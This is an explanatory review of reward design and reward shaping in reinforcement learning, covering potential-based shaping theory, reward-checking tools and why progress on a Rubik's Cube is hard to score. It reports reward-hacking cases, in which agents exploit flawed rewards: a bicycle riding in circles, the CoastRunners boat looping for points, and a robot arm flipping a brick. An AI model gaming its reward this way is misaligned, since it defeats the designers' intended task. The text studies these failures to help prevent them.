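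In the researchers' test, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map contains dirt and grass, and the designer never thinks about lava, which covers 5% of the test map. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is no guide to how the robot should treat it. The robot therefore considers a range of weights for lava, plans for the worst of them, and goes round the lava. In simulation, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, though all the methods did worse when a classifier trained on the familiar terrains labelled each square first.

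A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They also simulated the designer, assuming that the designer's errors are random and that the reward mostly works in training. But Booth and colleagues' participants made errors that leaned in a consistent direction, and five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layouts. If P25 had designed for the hardest layout, this kind of inference would have treated standing at the water as evidence of what P25 wanted.

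### Designing for one environment at a time

A designer who writes one reward for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. Their program treats each reward as evidence about a single underlying intent, using the same model of the designer, and multiplies the probabilities. The robot then plans with the average of the rewards that remain plausible.

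They tested this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. The participants were recruited online and set the reward weights with sliders. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them at once, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Regret, the shortfall from the best plan under the intended reward, was also 69.8% lower in new environments.

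Further tests on the grids showed when the method helps. It had little advantage when every environment contained all five types of terrain, because each separate reward was then as hard to write as a joint one. When each environment had only two types, both methods were easy. The method clearly saved time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although it still produced better rewards.

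Participants in these studies could see the path they were supposed to produce, and the robot planned a new path whenever they moved a slider. Someone training an agent by reinforcement learning may wait hours or days to see the effect of a change, and may not know what the right behaviour looks like.

Designing rewards for separate environments helps only if the difficult ones are among them. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had a program choose the next environment, picking the one where the designer's answer would reveal most about the intended weights. They tested it with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, on a simulated car changing lanes. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards designed with random environments or the most crowded ones. Crowded roads were often a poor test because earlier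 revisions had already dealt with them. In one case the program proposed a road with only two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

Another option is to keep the flawed reward and learn a correction to it. In the repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a judge compares runs of the trained agent with runs of an existing reference policy, and the program learns a correction to make the reward agree with those judgements. Where the reward and the judge disagree, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one, because designers tend to give too much reward by mistake. For P25's reward, that would mean cutting the 0.3 for standing at the water. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the judgements in those tests came from a formula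 rather than from people.

### Checking a reward against a ranking

Training an agent is a slow way to find out that a reward is wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a check that needs no training, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of all the states and actions in one run. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories, and the coefficient is Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties, between that ranking and the ranking by return under the reward function.

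Their example is a car that can complete its trip (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. The reward's ranking matches theirs on five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Because the check compares whole runs, it can catch the mistake of rating states one at a time. A person would rank a run in which the agent eats above one in which it only drinks, but P25's reward would often do the opposite.

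Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two rewards for the hunger-and-thirst grid. Participants who saw only the rewards chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than guessing. With the coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and with an added chart of the two rankings, 95%. Their reported mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also seemed to work faster, but the difference was not statistically significant and the timing excluded the work of making the ranking. The ranking came from the task metric, which also determined the right answers, so the study measured how much a reliable ranking helps without testing how reliably an expert would produce one.

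Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simple game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. This time a person had made the comparisons by watching 148 pairs of video clips. All of the practitioners could see which clip in each pair their current weights scored higher, and six also saw the coefficient.

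Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five participants and 100% for the game's standard reward. The six also reported 30% less workload. Both groups are very small, and the standard error for the group of five is also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The coefficient hardly reduced the number of times participants adjusted their weights, which averaged 44 with it and 50 without.

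The same researchers then had a program adjust the weights to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards it learned from the 148 comparisons landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, about as good a result as practitioners got with the coefficient to guide them. The person making the comparisons has to recognise a better landing but does not have to choose any weights. Somebody still has to supply the eight quantities that the weights apply to.

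### A workflow for people who are not experts

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) addresses that gap with a three-step procedure that starts from a plain description of the task.

The designer begins by listing objectives and asking why each one matters, until the answers reach the most basic objectives. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways of saving time. Each basic objective then needs a measure, such as the duration of the trip in seconds. Choosing a good measure is difficult. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measure of collisions, but hard braking that prevents a collision would also score badly.

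Next, the designer draws a diagram of which measurements cause which, and an algorithm picks the cheapest set that covers every measurement that matters. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered. This is meant to avoid counting the same thing twice, one of the faults the driving review checked for. However, replacing an outcome with its causes can mean rewarding the agent for how it does the task, and a weighted sum of the causes may not track the outcome well.

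The last step is to set the weights by asking people to choose between invented outcomes. For example, your choice between a 30-minute trip for $5 and a 20-minute trip for $8 shows whether ten minutes are worth more than $3 to you. If a minute is worth between $0 and $1, seven well-chosen questions narrow its value to within a cent, because each answer halves the remaining range. With $n$ weights, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to $n$ times the logarithm of the precision required.

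These questions are about whole trips, so the person answering never has to rate a single state or predict what small rewards will add up to. This is a good reason to expect the procedure to prevent mistakes like P25's. However, Shi and Knox offer proofs but no experiments. The proofs assume consistent answers, and one careless answer can permanently rule out the correct weights.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a closely related method, in which language models propose the measurements and comparisons between imagined outcomes set the weights. To keep the comparisons manageable, the two outcomes in each pair differed in at most two measurements. On simulated pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway driving, the resulting rewards ranked runs more accurately than rewards that a language model wrote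 directly. A known reward function or a language model made the comparisons, so the experiments do not show how consistently people would answer.

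## Can hints be added without changing the task?

Rankings and comparisons help a designer notice a bad hint after writing it. For one class of hints, a 1999 theorem guarantees in advance that the best policy stays the same. Designers often work without such a guarantee, and none of the eight driving papers that Knox and colleagues checked for it discussed it. Three well-documented cases show what can happen without one.

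### Three hints that backfired

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Riding a circle with a 20-metre radius takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres further away. Each lap therefore earned a net reward, and the agent could repeat it for as long as it stayed upright.

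OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players. Finishing the course normally could not earn as much, because the targets in the lagoon kept reappearing.

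The third case is a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, found that the arm did not learn this from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise. They added rewards of 0.125 when the fingers were around the brick and 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which should be possible only if the arm is holding it. One version they tried while designing these hints calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent flipped the brick over. Presumably this lifted the point high enough to earn the reward and was easier than grasping the brick.

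Another version of the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A stacked brick earned 1 per step and a held brick at most 0.5, but the agent would have had to give up the grasping reward before it had ever received the stacking reward. A third version learned a grip that was no use for stacking.

The reward that finally worked also included two smooth terms, one for moving the fingers towards the first brick and one for carrying that brick towards the second. Popov and colleagues needed no hints when they started episodes at points along the successful runs of a trained arm, but this requires an agent that can already do the task.

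### Hints that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the hint. Their remedy is to give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to make the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor as in the return. Roughly speaking, the agent earns extra reward when the potential rises and loses it when the potential falls. The theorem is that adding $F$ to any reward function leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

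To see why, add up the discounted hints over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state along the way appears twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the two terms cancel (a telescoping sum). If the task goes on forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The hints then change the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the policies keep their order. A policy that is nearly the best with the hints is therefore nearly the best without them.

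An example in Klassen's slides has four states in a row, followed by a goal. Each step between the four states earns a reward of −1, the step into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage the agent to move forward, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward step among the four states. A forward step now earns 2 and a backward step still earns −1, so going forward and back again earns a total of 1.

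Suppose the designer instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. A forward step still earns 2, but a backward step now costs 4. Going forward and back costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. Starting from the first state, the totals are:

| Route | Task reward only | With 3 per forward step | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
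| One lap, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten laps, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The agent can always get more reward under the plain bonus by adding another lap. Potentials make every total 9 higher than with the task reward alone, so going straight to the goal remains the best route.

The bicycle's reward would have had this form, apart from discounting, if the penalty for riding away from the goal had equalled the reward for riding towards it. The same change fixes an example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, where a soccer-playing agent earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over. If the potential is higher while the agent is touching the ball, the agent gives back the bonus each time it loses contact.

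By OpenAI's account, the score was the boat's whole reward, although DeepMind (2020) presents the boat as another case of shaping that was not potential-based. The theorem says that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of the original reward, so it could have helped here only if someone had first written a separate reward for finishing the race.

### Where the episode ends

If an episode can end, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish, and it may differ between policies. For example, if a car's potential is the number of metres it has covered and there is no discounting, a car that crashes after 500 metres earns 500 more points in hints than one that stays parked, much as it did under the CARLA reward.

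The usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero. The car then loses the 500 points when it crashes, so its hints add up to zero whether it crashes or stays parked. It also loses all its hint points when it reaches the destination, so the task reward has to make arriving worthwhile. In Klassen's example, the goal could keep its potential of 9 only because every episode ended at the same goal and there was no discounting.

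In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) credits Grześ (2017) with the analysis of this condition and warns that a program that learns its potentials will not meet it automatically, so the designer has to impose it.

### Are all other hints unsafe?

Ng and colleagues also proved that any hint without the potential form changes the best policy in some environment. Such a hint may still do no harm in the designer's own environment. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, changes to the reward that lack this form may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. The exception is multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, which is also safe.

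The corridor with five squares shows the difference. Keep the reward of 1 for reaching square 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, and add a bonus $b$ for every step to the right. An agent on square 4 can finish and earn $1 + b$, or it can step back and forth forever and earn

$$b\,(0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots) \approx 4.74\,b$$

Finishing is better as long as $b$ is below about 0.27, so a bonus of 0.2 is harmless here, although it does not have the potential form. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.02. The designer can calculate the limit because the corridor is so simple. Nobody can do this for a robot arm or a car, so a guarantee that holds in every environment is much more useful there.

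Even so, *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) reports that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and that most applications rely on carefully hand-written rewards that may change the best policy.

### A potential works like a first guess

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how soon the agent will find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for a learner that keeps a table of estimated returns $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, shaping with a potential is equivalent to changing the table's initial values.

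Compare two Q-learning agents. One starts with the table $Q$ and receives the hints. The other receives no hints, but its table starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. After each step, a Q-learning agent corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, which is the difference between what it now expects and what it expected before. For the agent without hints, the error is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right]$$

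Moving the two potentials to the front turns this into

$$r + F(s,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

which is the error of the agent with hints. Given the same experience, both agents make the same corrections, and their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$. That amount is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action looks best. The two agents therefore behave identically under any rule that depends only on the differences between actions, which covers almost every rule in common use. Wiewiora's advice for small problems is to skip the hints and fill in the table.

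A potential is thus a first guess at the value of each state, and a bad guess can take a long time to correct. Suppose a dead end has a potential of 10 but a true value of 0, and the agent currently rates staying there above leaving. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, each step in the dead end lowers the agent's rating of staying by $0.1 \times (1 - 0.99)$, or 0.1%. The rating takes almost 700 steps to fall from 10 to 5. The potential doesn't change which policy is best, and the agent will eventually leave, but if the training budget is limited, training may end before the agent learns that policy.

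Guesses that are too low can be worse. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, an agent whose initial estimates are below the true values may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to first find the goal. In environments without randomness, estimates that are too high avoid this because every untried action still looks promising.

This also helps explain an odd result. Adding the same constant to every potential should not change which policy is best, but Bahrpeyma reports a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that it measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks. In Wiewiora's terms, the constant raises or lowers every first guess, so it can affect the speed of learning. However, his proof covers only values stored in tables, and a neural network can behave differently.

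### The best potential is the solution

If a potential is a guess at the value function, the ideal potential is the value function itself. In the corridor, squares 1 to 4 would have potentials of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A step right from square 2 would give a reward of $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$, while a step left would give $0.9 \times 0.729 - 0.81 \approx -0.15$. Every correct step gives 0 in total and every wrong one gives less, so the agent only has to consider the reward for its next step. But anyone who had these numbers could already work out the best policy from them.

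In practice designers use an approximation. Klassen describes two that Ng and colleagues tested on grids where each step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. For a grid with a single goal, they estimated the remaining cost as the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five stages. Here they estimated the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly, $t$. For an agent that had completed $n$ stages, the potential was

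$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

so an agent with two flags has a potential of $-t/2$. To write the first potential, the designer has to know that distance is a good measure of progress on this grid. The second also takes knowledge of the stages that lead to the goal.

The theorem protects designers from changing the task by mistake, which helps those who are unsure how hints add up, but they still need to know what counts as progress. The number of correctly placed stickers on a Rubik's Cube is a legitimate potential, even though it is a poor guide to how many moves remain.

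Gupta and colleagues analyzed how much an approximate value function can speed up learning. They assume that the designer provides an estimate $\tilde V$, and that the true value $V^*$ of every state is at most $\beta$ times the estimate, for some $\beta \ge 1$. Their algorithm gives the agent a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, scales that bonus by $\tilde V$, and caps its own value estimate for each state at $\beta\tilde V$. It doesn't add $\tilde V$ itself to the reward.

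This ceiling lets the agent rule out actions and states. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads to a state with an estimate of 0.3, while the best available action is worth 0.8. If $\beta$ is 1.5, the first action is worth at most 0.45, so the agent can soon stop trying it. The agent can also ignore every state reachable only through such actions. If $\beta$ is 3, the ceiling is 0.9, so the agent has to keep investigating the action. Gupta and colleagues proved that the main part of the learning effort then depends on the number of remaining states, which may be far smaller than the total.

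The researchers tested this in small mazes. The estimates helped most in a long corridor where the agent started in the middle and the goal was at one end, since the agent could rule out the other half. They helped less in a corridor that led only towards the goal. On an open grid, estimates did little harm unless they were very poor, but poor estimates slowed the agent significantly in the corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal. The researchers made all these estimates by randomly distorting the true value function. The experiments therefore show how useful a nearly correct solution is, but not how a designer would get one.

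### Potentials that change during training

If the designer can't supply a good potential, the agent might improve one as it learns. In *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Laud and DeJong (2002) compared fixed hints, changing hints and no hints on a simulated walking task, and concluded that changing hints can greatly improve learning in the right circumstances.

In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. As Bahrpeyma explains, the terms still cancel if the hint uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

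$$F_k(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

This is easy to get wrong in modern systems, which store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. Updating both makes the hint valid again, but the agent's learning problem then changes slightly with every update.

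*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of the value function, multiplied by a scale $\eta$, as the potential. This requires no knowledge of the task, and it can be added to many existing algorithms by changing one line of code. In tests on 40 Atari games, with 10 million training steps and five runs per setting, the algorithm learned faster with these hints than without them. A scale of about 2 gave the best overall results.

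Their game-by-game comparison is less convincing, because it reports the best of six scales for each game. With only five runs per setting, some of the six would probably beat the unshaped agent by luck. The proof that the method converges also doesn't cover these experiments, because it requires $\eta$ to be below $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is about 0.005 for a discount factor of 0.99. Even the smallest scale they tried, 0.5, would satisfy this only with a discount factor below one third, and an agent with that setting would give little weight to rewards more than a few moves ahead.

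This method also helps little before the agent's first success. If the estimates start at zero and the agent has never earned a reward, the potential is zero everywhere, so the hints are zero too. This matters little in most video games because they award points often.

Bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states help the agent even before its first success. But they are not potential-based, so they can permanently draw the agent away from the task. Bahrpeyma describes a correction that Forbes and colleagues published in 2025. It uses the agent's own estimates to adjust the bonus at each step, so that the best actions for the task remain best with the bonus included. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game known for its rare rewards, the corrected agent kept the benefit of the bonus, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. The guarantee assumes that training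 settles on a stable policy, and the correction relies on estimates that are least accurate early in training, when the agent most needs guidance.

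## Why is progress on a Rubik's Cube so hard to score?

On a grid, the number of squares to the goal makes a serviceable potential. A Rubik's Cube has no measure that obvious.

### One solved state among 4.3 × 10¹⁹

Each of the cube's six faces has nine stickers. The six centre stickers don't move relative to one another. The other 48 are on 20 movable pieces, 8 corners with three stickers each and 12 edges with two. Turning a face moves four corners and four edges.

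As a learning problem, the cube has 12 actions (a quarter-turn of each face in either direction) and a single goal state. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (Allen, Katz and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of states at about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ and cites a calculation by Tomas Rokicki that 26 quarter-turns are enough to solve the cube from any of them.

Most states are nearly that far away. There are 12 choices for the first turn and at most 11 useful ones for each later turn, since one of the 12 would only undo the turn before. That gives about $6.7 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of 18 turns or fewer, which can reach at most about 15% of the states, so at least 84% are 19 or more turns from solved.

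Suppose the reward is 1 for solving the cube and 0 otherwise, and the agent starts by turning faces at random. A thoroughly scrambled cube is equally likely to be in any state, and another random turn doesn't change that, so each turn has one chance in $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ of solving it. An agent that made a billion turns a second for a year would have less than one chance in a thousand of solving the cube, and it would learn nothing until it did.

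### Does it help to penalise every move?

The designer could instead give a reward of −1 for every action until the agent reaches the goal. This also requires only the ability to recognise success, and in some environments it greatly reduces the time needed to find the goal. Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent with no prior information needs at least exponential time to find a goal. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that penalising each action, or changing the agent's initial estimates, is enough to avoid this.

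Their version of Q-learning starts with a table of zeros and always picks the action with the highest entry. If only the goal earns a reward, every entry stays at zero until the first success, so an action the agent has tried a hundred times looks as good as one it has never tried. With a penalty of 1 per action, the initial zeros are over-optimistic guesses. Each attempt tends to lower the entry for that action, and the agent moves on to others.

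In the 21-square corridor where every step left sends the agent back to the start, an agent moving at random needed about two million steps on average to reach the goal. With the penalty, a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, each step on balance lowers the sum of the agent's table of action values by one, and no entry can fall below the true value of its action. The true values add up to −630, so the agent can't take much more than 630 steps.

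In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons give a worst case that grows as $n^3$ for environments with $n$ states, where actions have fixed effects and every state can be reached from every other. They also show that no algorithm that has to learn what each action does by trying it can improve on this growth rate across all such environments.

The cube has $n = 4.3 \times 10^{19}$ states. Even an agent that never visited the same state twice would go through half of them on average before finding the solved one. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calculated that this would take 700,000 years at a million twists a second. Random turning would take only about twice as long, so discouraging repetition helps very little. The agent needs some indication of which states are closer to the goal.

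### Counting what is in place

The most obvious measure of progress is the number of pieces in the right place. Two cubes show what is wrong with it.

Take a solved cube and give one face a quarter-turn. Eight of the 20 pieces are now out of place, and one turn puts them all back. Now take a solved cube and swap three of its corners around in a cycle, leaving everything else alone. Only three pieces are out of place, but even the easiest cube of this kind takes eight quarter-turns to solve. (The number has to be even, because each quarter-turn is an odd permutation of the corners and a cycle of three is an even one. No sequence of two, four or six turns works.)

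Counting pieces therefore ranks the two cubes in the wrong order. Counting stickers of the wrong colour does too, because the single turn leaves 12 of them and the three corners have only nine stickers in total.

Korf checked whether such cases are exceptions. He used the 2×2×2 cube, which consists only of corners and has 3,674,160 states, few enough for a computer to find the exact distance of every one from the solved state. The average was 8.76 moves and the maximum 11, with a half-turn counting as one move. Korf then tested four measures of progress:

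- the number of pieces in the right position and the right orientation
- one point for each piece in the right position and one for each in the right orientation
- the number of neighbouring pairs that are correct relative to each other, wherever they are on the cube
- the number of moves each piece would need if it were the only one to fix, added up over all pieces

None of the four measures correlated positively with the true distance. For almost every score on every measure, the states with that score averaged within 10% of 8.76 moves from solved. The main exceptions were states that scored nearly as well as the solved cube, and these were further away than average. No group of states with the same score on any measure was even one move closer than average.

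Korf also tried the measures on the full cube, where they did not reduce the amount of searching. These were the best measures he could think of, so a better one may exist, but he expected it to be complex.

### Breaking what is already finished

People who solve the cube by hand make visible progress, finishing one part and then another. Korf uses the idea of subgoals, such as putting one particular piece in place, to explain why this progress is hard to score. Subgoals are serializable if the solver can achieve them in some order without ever undoing an earlier one, as is usually possible when packing a suitcase. The cube's subgoals aren't serializable, because the piece that still needs to move shares every face with pieces that are already right. All the published methods Korf knew of break finished parts, at least temporarily, to fix the remaining ones.

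The eight-turn solution for three corners is a good example. Hold the cube so that the three corners are on top. One such cube has this solution:

1. Turn the right face clockwise, the back face clockwise and the right face anticlockwise. This replaces one corner of the front layer and leaves the rest of that layer as it was.
2. Turn the front face clockwise, which brings a different corner to the same spot.
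3. Undo the three turns of step 1. This repairs the damage elsewhere on the cube, but with the new corner in place of the old one.
4. Turn the front face back.

Here is the number of pieces out of place or wrongly oriented along the way:

| Turns left | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces wrong | 3 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 15 | 18 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

Three turns before the end, 18 of the 20 pieces are wrong. If the potential is the number of correct pieces, the agent loses 6 points on the first turn, and its running total stays below its starting value until the last turn. To find an improvement by looking ahead, the agent would have to search all eight turns, which means considering up to 234 million sequences.

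Making each subgoal "get one move closer to the solved state" would avoid the problem. But Korf points out in *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* that exhaustive search was the only known way to compute that distance, the cost-to-go, for an arbitrary state.

Mathematicians have since found a less trivial subgoal that a solver can reach and then keep. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes Herbert Kociemba's two-phase method. The first phase orients every piece correctly and puts the four edges that belong in the middle layer somewhere in that layer. The solver can then finish using only turns of the top and bottom and half-turns of the sides, none of which undoes what the first phase achieved.

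However, about 20 billion states fit this description, and most of them would look thoroughly scrambled to anyone who didn't know what to check. Finding the subgoal took group theory, and the program still has to search within each phase, using large tables of precomputed distances.

Korf's solution was a program that treats a whole sequence of turns, which he called a macro, as one action. Each macro puts one more piece in place and restores all the earlier ones by the time it ends, so the number of finished pieces never falls from one action to the next. The program needs only 238 macros for the entire cube, because the number of macros depends on the sum of the possible positions at each stage rather than their product, which determines the number of states. It found them in about 15 minutes on a computer of the early 1980s. Its solutions averaged about 90 turns, fewer than most people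 need.

### Making the count informative

Allen and colleagues tested the same idea with a program with no list of stages. It measures progress by goal counting, or counting the variables that differ from the goal. Their simulator describes the cube with 48 variables, one for each movable sticker. The program keeps a list of the states it has found and always continues from the one with the lowest count, so it can back out of dead ends. They gave it 100 scrambled cubes and a limit of 2 million states for each.

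| Actions available | Cubes solved | Average number of states examined |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-turns only | 0 of 100 | Over 2 million |
| Quarter-turns and 576 random sequences | 0 of 100 | Over 2 million |
| Quarter-turns and 576 learned sequences | 100 of 100 | 171,331 |
| Quarter-turns and 576 expert sequences | 100 of 100 | 30,229 |

Using only quarter-turns, the program reduced the count to an average of 11.8 stickers and got no further. It had presumably reached cubes like the one with three wrong corners, which score well but are many turns from solved.

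Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to how many variables one action changes. Goal counting treats each variable as a separate problem. That works if an action can fix one variable without changing the others, but a quarter-turn changes 20 of the cube's 48 variables. To isolate this effect, they simulated a combination lock with ten two-digit dials. When each action changed one dial, the correlation between the count and the true distance was 1. When actions changed two dials on average, the correlation fell to 0.20, and with three dials it was 0.11.

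The learned sequences restore this match. The program found them by searching for short sequences that change as few stickers as possible, without using the goal. The search took a million simulated moves, and the same sequences were then reused for every cube. They worked just as well when the researchers replaced the solved state with random target patterns. The eight-turn sequence for three corners changes few stickers in this way. As a single action, it takes the count of wrong pieces straight from 3 to 0, so the program never has to accept the count of 18 in between. Random sequences of the same lengths don't help because they scramble more stickers than they fix.

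So a simple count can guide a search on the cube if a person or program first finds suitable actions. But the solutions found with the learned sequences were long, averaging 378 quarter-turns, compared with about 60 for human speed-solvers, and any position can be solved in 26 or fewer. The search also used an exact simulator, which let the program return to any earlier state. An agent learning by trial and error would face the same misleading count without that advantage.

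### Giving language models a progress score

CubeBench compares several progress scores, but it gives them to models as information and doesn't use them for training. Gao and colleagues asked large language models to solve cubes by writing and running code. After each turn, a model received either no score or the change in one of three measures: the number of solved faces, the number of correct stickers, or the number of stages completed in a standard beginner's method.

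These are GPT-5's success rates. The "near" cubes were one to four quarter-turns from solved and the "far" ones 8 to 20.

| Score after each turn | Near cubes, described in text | Near cubes, shown as a flat picture | Far cubes, either form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Solved faces | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Correct stickers | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Stages completed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |

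When GPT-5 had a full description in text, it did worst with the score that contains the most expertise. But each success rate for near cubes comes from only 20 cubes, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.50 is five cubes and could easily be chance. The improvement from 0.75 to 0.85 is two cubes. The effect of the scores also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.05 without a score to 0.25 with the sticker count, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing from any of the scores.

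The gains with pictures are probably weak evidence about measuring progress on the cube, because GPT-5 often failed to work out the cube's state from a picture and a score gave it another source of information. In one run that Gao and colleagues describe, the model fetched the picture only once, at the end, and based its whole search on the score.

Brute force also accounted for much of GPT-5's success. Without a score, it averaged about 86,000 turns per attempt on near cubes described in text. There are only about 16,000 useful sequences of four turns to try, but 234 million of eight turns, which helps explain why it failed on every far cube. When the models had to plan their moves without code, GPT-5's success rate on near cubes fell from 0.75 to 0.25. With a ready-made solver, it solved 95% of the cubes described in text, near and far alike.

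Newer models have replaced all of these. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested some later ones, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, including the cube with scrambles of increasing length. Across the puzzles, accuracy was high on easy versions and then dropped abruptly, often by more than half. The paper did not compare progress scores, and current models are stronger than those it tested. A current model that can write long programs might write one of the known solvers, which would make a progress score unnecessary.

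### What a layer-by-layer score rewards

CubeBench bases its stage score on the beginner's method, which solves the cube in layers. The seven stages are, in order, a cross on the bottom face, the bottom corners, the edges of the middle layer, a cross on the top face, the positions of the top edges, the positions of the top corners, and their orientation. A cube scores the number of the highest stage it has completed, from 0 for a scrambled cube to 7 for a solved one.

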